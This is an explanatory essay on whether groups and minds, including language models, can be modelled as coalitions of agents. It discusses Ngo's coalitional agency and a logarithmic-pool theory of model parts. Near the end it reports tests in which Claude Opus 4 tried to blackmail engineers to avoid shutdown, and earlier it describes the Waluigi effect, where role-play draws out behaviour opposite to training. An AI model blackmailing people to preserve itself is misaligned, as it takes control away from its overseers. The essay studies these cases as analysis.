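Suppose instead that Ruth and Daniel have become so robotic that they recruit no matter what happens. Their mechanisms are now independent, so the proposition about traffic lights applies, and a cult of only these two can't be a non-trivial agent. It would go on recruiting even after recruiting stopped serving its goals. Under this definition, a cult can't gain agency by taking all of it from every member, because at least one person has to adapt, such as a leader whose orders the others follow.

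### A country with goals for its citizens

The framework meets Kulveit's same-type requirement because countries and citizens are both decision-makers in causal games and fit the same definition of an agent. In the upper model, the country replaces its citizens, so the framework also avoids the impossible combinations that arose when the firm played alongside its own employees.

This replacement makes it hard to represent what a country does to its citizens. In the simulation, the taxes and campaigns come from outside, and no country has goals about what its citizens want. A modeller could let a country pay for a campaign that changes its citizens' a, but these numbers also determine A, so the country would be choosing its own utility function. If there were only one country and it used Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, its highest possible utility would be A²/(4(B + D)). A campaign that raised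 everyone's a by 30 per cent would increase this by 69 per cent. The country would therefore want its citizens to like pollution more, just as the firm built from its employees' utilities wanted them to like dull work.

Causal games can represent influence on preferences when the two parties are separate. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system whose content recommendations change a user's opinions. They ask whether the system would recommend different things if her opinions responded differently to what she saw. If so, they regard the influence as goal-directed. One could ask the same about a firm's loyalty scheme for its employees. The firm is trying to make them loyal if it would drop the scheme on learning that the scheme had no effect on loyalty, but it may have another reason if it would keep the scheme anyway.

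To put this test into a causal game, the modeller must include both the firm and its employees, and be able to change how the employees respond while holding the firm's decision rule fixed. If the managers who run the scheme are also employees, changing how all the employees respond also changes the firm's rule. The modeller can separate the managers from the other staff, but the model then represents managers who want loyal subordinates and no longer includes the firm as a whole.

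## A language model described as a coalition of parts

The members in the earlier cases were mostly people, but a single mind might also be a group. Kulveit suggests that training may leave an AI made up of "smaller AIs", such as one oriented towards helping the user and another towards avoiding harm. In March 2025 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had recently left OpenAI, sketched a theory of coalitional agency that would cover such an AI as well as a firm or a country. In this theory, every agent consists of parts that compete and cooperate, and each part consists of smaller parts that do the same. Ngo wants the theory to be scale-free, meaning that it holds for the whole agent and for each of its parts.

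Ngo starts from the two theories of agency he considers the best available, expected-utility theory and active inference. Expected-utility theory can describe agents who bargain with each other, but he thinks its way of merging them into one agent is too inflexible. Active inference explains how an agent builds up its beliefs and goals, but as far as he knows, nobody can yet use it to describe bargaining between goals inside one agent.

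### Sharing a cake

Suppose Lena and Max each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and want to form a single expected-utility maximiser. By Harsanyi's theorem, its utility would be a weighted sum of theirs. If Lena's weight is 0.6 and Max's is 0.4, each slice adds more to the sum when Lena gets it, so she gets the whole cake. If the weights are equal, all divisions are equally good, and the smallest bribe could decide who gets everything. The merged agent can't prefer tossing a coin for the cake to both giving it all to Lena and giving it all to Max, because the toss's expected utility is the average of those two outcomes. Even if they tossed a coin, the loser would have a reason to break the agreement.

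The example works only if a second slice is worth as much as the first. The two people served by Critch and Russell's robot each valued half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30, so with equal weights the best plan was to split it. Ngo's broader worry is that once Lena and Max have merged, nothing protects their separate interests in situations they didn't foresee. To build the right weighted sum, they must also ask each other what they want, which gives both a reason to exaggerate.

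Ngo therefore thinks that members should agree on a procedure that each does best by following. Economists call such a procedure incentive-compatible. For example, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Bargaining over procedures also saves the members from settling every possible future case in advance. However, cutting and choosing has no beliefs or goals. Kulveit made the same objection to votes that produce a contract, since a contract isn't an agent either.

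### Markets, auctions and votes

To recover beliefs and goals, Ngo starts instead with an active inference agent. He defines a part as a cluster of roughly consistent beliefs and goals. When parts make conflicting predictions, the usual method is to average the predictions, giving more weight to the more confident ones. A part could then gain influence by adjusting what it reports, so Ngo would replace the averaging with three mechanisms.

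The parts would settle their predictions in a betting market, much like the reasoners built as markets, because observations eventually show which predictions were right. They would choose actions by auction, as in the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, where bidders lose money if they exaggerate what they can deliver. The highest bidder would carry out its whole plan, because a complicated plan works only if one part controls every step. Neither the market nor the auction can settle which goals to judge plans by, since no later observation shows that a goal was correct. Ngo suggests choosing goals by random ballot, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

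A random ballot encourages compromise. Suppose two parts with equal votes each value their own favourite at 10 and the other's at 0, so each expects 5 from the ballot. If both value a third option at 7, they gain by agreeing to vote for it. One drawback, Ngo points out, is that parts have a reason to start with extreme positions to win concessions.

The whole would then have market prices as its beliefs and the result of the vote as its goals. Ngo hypothesises that expected-utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions together would often end up with something like this arrangement. He offers it as a rough sketch. A proof would need to specify how the three mechanisms interact, for example whether a part that grows rich in the betting market can buy votes.

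Ngo also prefers the word "coalitional" to Kulveit's "hierarchical". In a comment on Kulveit's post, he argued that a theory with three layers that each do a different job would be hierarchical but not scale-free, whereas coalitions usually divide into smaller coalitions, as countries divide into provinces. Kulveit also wants a scale-free theory. His Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group uses "hierarchical" to distinguish vertical relations from the horizontal ones that game theory studies.

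The choice of word still affects which examples come to mind. Members of a coalition bargain over goals they already have. This describes a parliament or a business partnership better than it describes the cult, which changed what Ruth wanted and didn't need to bargain with her.

### Agents as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) gives a mathematical theory of how parts could form a whole. It represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. For a language model, an outcome is a possible next piece of text, and the distribution gives the probability that the model will produce it. The agent's utility for an outcome is the natural logarithm of that probability, so more probable outcomes have higher utility.

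There are two standard ways to combine the distributions P₁, P₂ and so on, using weights β₁, β₂ and so on that sum to one. The linear pool is the weighted average:

P(o) = Σ βᵢ × Pᵢ(o)

The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms instead, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities together with the weights as powers:

P(o) = Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Dietrich's theorem used this rule for beliefs alone. Here it also adds up the members' utilities with fixed weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and then turns the sum back into a distribution.

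Lee and colleagues have a practical reason to prefer the logarithmic pool. A language model gives each possible next word a score, raises the number e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. If each score is a sum of contributions from several parts, these probabilities are a logarithmic pool of those parts.

A part gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own:

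Gain = Σ P(o) ln Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) ln Pᵢ(o)

Suppose a language model can reply to a question with a plain answer, a joke or a warning. It has two equally weighted parts, a joking part and a cautious part.

| | Joking part alone | Cautious part alone | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 |
| Joke | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0505 | 0.011 |
| Warning | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0505 | 0.011 |
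| Expected utility of each part | −0.333 | −0.333 | −0.561 | −0.204 |

In the logarithmic pool, the plain answer starts with 0.899, because both parts give it that probability. The joke and the warning each start with the square root of 0.1 × 0.001, which is 0.01. The three values add up to 0.919, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Both parts gain about 0.129.

### Where the gain comes from

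Both parts prefer the plain answer. On its own, the joking part jokes one time in ten, although a plain answer would give it more utility. In the pool, the cautious part almost vetoes jokes and the joking part almost vetoes warnings, so the plain answer becomes more likely. Each part loses a little utility because the other's favourite alternative sometimes appears, but it gains more from the extra plain answers.

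The joking part could get a higher expected utility alone than the pool gives it. If it squared its own probabilities and rescaled them, it would give the plain answer 98.8 per cent of the time, and its expected utility would rise to −0.133. In terms of the simulated voters described earlier, this doubles the precision with which it picks its favourite. So in this example, the group helps its members by being more decisive than they are, and a member that could become more decisive on its own would have no reason to join.

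The choice of utility function also needs a better defence. Lee and colleagues choose log-probability because language models are trained to maximise it. But training scores a model on text from its training data, whereas the formula for the gain scores each part on text that the group produces. If one reply in ten in the data were a joke and the rest were the same plain answer, training would severely penalise a model that never joked. Under the formula, however, a part that joked equally often would score highest in a group that always gave the plain answer.

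### When everyone can gain

Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool cannot make some members better off without making others worse off. A linear pool is the same as picking a member at random and letting it decide, like the random dictator in the pollution simulation. In the example, the joking part gets −0.333 when it decides and −0.789 when the cautious part does, for an average of −0.561. One member may gain if its partner is more decisive, but the weighted average of the gains is always negative unless the members are identical.

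Ngo's random ballot would have the same problem if each part voted for its favourite. It can do better only because the parts can agree on a compromise before they vote.

With only two outcomes, the logarithmic pool fails too. Suppose one part gives a plain answer with probability 0.9 and a joke otherwise, and another gives a plain answer with probability 0.6. The pool's probability of a plain answer always lies between these two, and with equal weights it is 0.79. Both parts prefer plain answers, so the second part gains and the first loses. If the parts preferred different replies, both would lose.

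With three or more outcomes, all members can gain, for any number of members and any weights, as long as no member has all the weight. In the proof, the members share a favourite outcome, and each has its own second choice that the others almost never pick. The joking and cautious parts are built this way. If a group's distribution can be divided into members who all gain, so can every distribution close enough to it.

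Some parts can't form such a group, whatever weights they are given. Suppose one part gives the three replies probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Each part gains only if the group picks its favourite reply more than 80 per cent of the time, and the group can't do that for both.

Nearly identical members can't all gain either. Their small differences must cancel out in the pool, so if one member is slightly less decisive than the group, another is slightly more decisive and loses by joining.

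### Splitting a part into smaller parts

The logarithmic pool meets Kulveit's same-type requirement, because the group and its members are all probability distributions. It also works at several levels. If a part divides into smaller parts that split its weight and pool to give its distribution, the distribution of the whole doesn't change.

The gains don't carry over in the same way to the parts of a part. Suppose the joking part consists of two equal parts. One prefers to joke, with probabilities of 0.4 for a plain answer, 0.599 for a joke and 0.001 for a warning. For the two to pool to the joking part's probabilities, the other must have probabilities of about 0.991, 0.008 and 0.0005. When the joking part joins the cautious one, the first smaller part's expected utility falls from −0.680 to −0.977, because the whole model hardly ever jokes. The second's falls from −0.052 to −0.144, because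 the whole model is less likely to give a plain answer than it is. Both lose, although the part they make up gains. Lee and colleagues prove that this can happen in general, so a group that benefits all its members may still harm the members' members.

An observer can choose the smaller parts almost as she likes, which is a harder problem. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability divides into any number of different parts. Their construction lets her pick all the parts but one freely and then calculate the last. Even if certain parts are fixed in advance, adding two more is enough to make the pool match the original distribution. An observer could therefore describe the same model as a joker and a pedant, or as a saint and a criminal. Kosoy's test had a similar weakness, since an observer could invent a goal that fit what a pair of players did.

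### Luigi and Waluigi

Some users of language models have found that after training has made a model helpful, it can become easier to get the opposite behaviour from it, for example through role-play. They call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's video games. Lee and colleagues propose a mechanism for it based on the weights of a model's parts.

Suppose a model can give a kind or a cruel reply. It has a Luigi part that is kind with probability 0.88, a Waluigi part that is kind with probability 0.12, and a neutral part that is kind half the time. Luigi and Waluigi each have a weight of 0.3 and the neutral part has 0.4, so the model is kind half the time. If trainers raise Luigi's weight to 0.4 but keep the model's behaviour the same, Waluigi's weight must also rise to 0.4 to cancel Luigi's extra influence, and the neutral part's weight falls to 0.2.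 If the trainers instead let the share of kind replies rise to 52 per cent, Waluigi's weight must still rise to 0.36.

The theorem gives a lower limit for this rise. With one part opposed to Luigi, and leaving out a term that is negligible for small changes, the limit is

Rise in Waluigi's weight ≥ (δ × s² − ε × s) / c

Here δ is the rise in Luigi's weight, and ε is the largest change the trainers allow in the model's log-probabilities. s measures how strongly Luigi prefers some outcomes to others, and c measures how strongly Waluigi's preferences oppose Luigi's. In the example, s and c are both 1, δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.04, so the rise is at least 0.06.

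The theorem assumes that the parts stay fixed while their weights change, and that the model's overall behaviour changes very little. Lee and colleagues justify the second assumption on the grounds that a small change keeps the model in the region where all its parts can gain, and that developers often penalise large changes during training to preserve a model's abilities.

The paper's version with a single Waluigi also assumes that no part neutral or favourable to Luigi loses weight. Because the weights sum to one, Waluigi's weight must then fall when Luigi's rises, which contradicts the conclusion that it rises. The example avoids this contradiction because its neutral part loses weight. The paper's more general inequality allows this, and it also covers models with several parts opposed to Luigi.

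The remaining claim is close to common sense. If developers train a model to be kinder and its behaviour hardly changes, something must be counteracting the training. If its behaviour changes as much as Luigi's extra weight alone would change it, nothing has to counteract the training, and the theorem doesn't predict a stronger Waluigi. Developers usually train a model to change its behaviour, so it matters a great deal how tight the limit is in practice.

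Lee and colleagues also prove that, for a given small amount of change, trainers can reduce bad behaviour more by first bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it than by strengthening Luigi alone. Suppose a model is equally likely to be kind, rude or deceptive, and its trainers want less deception. Strengthening Luigi makes rudeness and deception equally less likely, so some of the permitted change is used up on rudeness. If Waluigi makes deception in particular more likely, the trainers can target deception by lowering Waluigi's weight. When the typical change in log-probability is 0.1, strengthening Luigi cuts deception from 33 to about 31 per cent, and suppressing Waluigi cuts it to about 29 per cent.

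This advantage exists only if Waluigi can be used to change the model in a way that the other parts can't. If the model can give only a kind or a cruel reply, strengthening Luigi has the same effect as weakening Waluigi, so there is no advantage. Lee and colleagues also caution that names such as "Luigi" label components of a probability model, which need not correspond to any identifiable persona or circuit in a real language model.

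### Expecting is different from wanting

Using a single distribution for both beliefs and desires simplifies the mathematics, but it misdescribes anyone who expects something she doesn't want. Suppose a patient thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of staying ill. If her distribution represents what she believes, her utility is ln 0.9 = −0.105 for staying ill and ln 0.1 = −2.303 for recovering, so under the theory she wants to stay ill.

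Keeping beliefs and desires apart causes a different problem. Lee and colleagues begin with a more general version that allows members any utility, so everyone can gain even with only two outcomes. Suppose one farmer needs rain but is 90 per cent sure it will stay dry, and another needs dry weather but is 90 per cent sure it will rain. Their pooled forecast is 50 per cent. Both now expect to do better, but the weather hasn't changed. The gain is real only if the group's distribution determines what happens. A language model's distribution does determine its words, so the theory suits language models better than partners like Ann and Bob, who disagreed about a railway station they didn't control.

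The theory might still help with one thing Kulveit hopes for, mathematics that can express a whole's kindness to its parts. He thinks people differ in how they treat their own conflicting desires. Some have what he calls an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, while he tries to find arrangements that suit all of his. A requirement that every part gains looks like a first attempt at defining this kindness.

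The cult shows why it isn't enough. Suppose Ruth, Daniel and the cult all have the same distribution, with a probability of 0.9 for recruiting and 0.1 for an evening at home. Ruth's expected utility is then the same under the cult's distribution as under her own, so under the theory she loses nothing. The same is true of a volunteer in the rescue team. If we instead measure Ruth's utility by the distribution she had before she joined, with 0.1 for recruiting and 0.9 for home, moving from that distribution to the cult's lowers her expected utility from −0.325 to −2.083. But then we again have to choose which of her preferences to count. Under the theory, a person who suppressed a desire until it matched the rest of her would also lose nothing.

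### Whether one mind is several agents

The theory describes what follows if a mind consists of agents, but people disagree about whether any mind does. In the comments on his post, Kulveit wrote that he expects the first AIs with general, human-level abilities to be "reasonably modelled as composite structure", much as a human mind can be. A commenter answered that one can describe a human mind as several agents, but that the description fits very poorly and achieves little. The commenter added that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The commenter expected the description to suit the first such AIs no better, since their separate components would have different tendencies but wouldn't be much like agents.

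Neither of them cited any studies. Kosoy took a position between the two. She thinks it is worth knowing when a system of agents counts as one agent, partly because the answer might show that AI researchers can safely treat each human as a single agent.

Kaj Sotala, who wrote a series of posts on multi-agent models of the mind, argues in *Sequence introduction* that treating a person as one agent with beliefs and goals is itself an approximation. It is often useful but leaves out details that sometimes matter. The sceptics could accept this and still deny that the missing details are smaller agents.

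They can point out that planning seems to need most of the brain working together, so a person can plan only one thing at a time. On this view, her goals take turns directing a single planner. They also compete in the background, but through learned associations rather than plans of their own. Suppose someone who is trying to save money hurriedly orders a pizza before thinking about the price. If hurrying has led to pizza in the past, a simple habit would produce this behaviour, even though it can look as if her desire for pizza had planned a way around her desire to save.

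Defining an agent as something that would act differently if its actions had different effects suggests a way to tell whether the appetite is an agent or a habit. Suppose the restaurant's app starts to show the price on every screen, so that hurrying no longer helps. If the appetite is an agent, she might immediately find herself using a new trick, such as telling herself that the pizza will also do for tomorrow's lunch. If it is a habit, she would keep hurrying for a while and then gradually stop. Even if she found a new trick at once, sceptics could say that her single planner had invented it while appetite was in charge. Answering them would require evidence that two planners with different goals were working against each other at the same time.

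Lee and colleagues mention tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. They suggest that the model had acquired a preference for preserving itself that its training hadn't rewarded. This behaviour doesn't favour describing the model as a coalition, because it is equally compatible with a separate part that wants to survive and with one agent that has several goals and gives survival too much weight.

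The mathematics of pooling doesn't settle whether a language model is a coalition, because a model's distribution always divides into parts. The theory also treats each step of the model's output separately. It doesn't require the parts to stay the same from one step to the next, and a persona that lasted for only one word wouldn't help anyone predict the model.

Researchers could make the idea testable by keeping a few parts fixed across thousands of prompts and varying only the weight given to each part. Most sets of parts would then fail to fit. They could also use some prompts to estimate how a change in training had shifted the weights, then check whether the new weights predicted the model's replies to other prompts. Success would show only that the model has stable components. To show that the components are agents, researchers would have to find that each one adapts to new circumstances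 in pursuit of its own goal, and that knowing this goal allows better predictions of the model's behaviour than treating the model as a single agent does.
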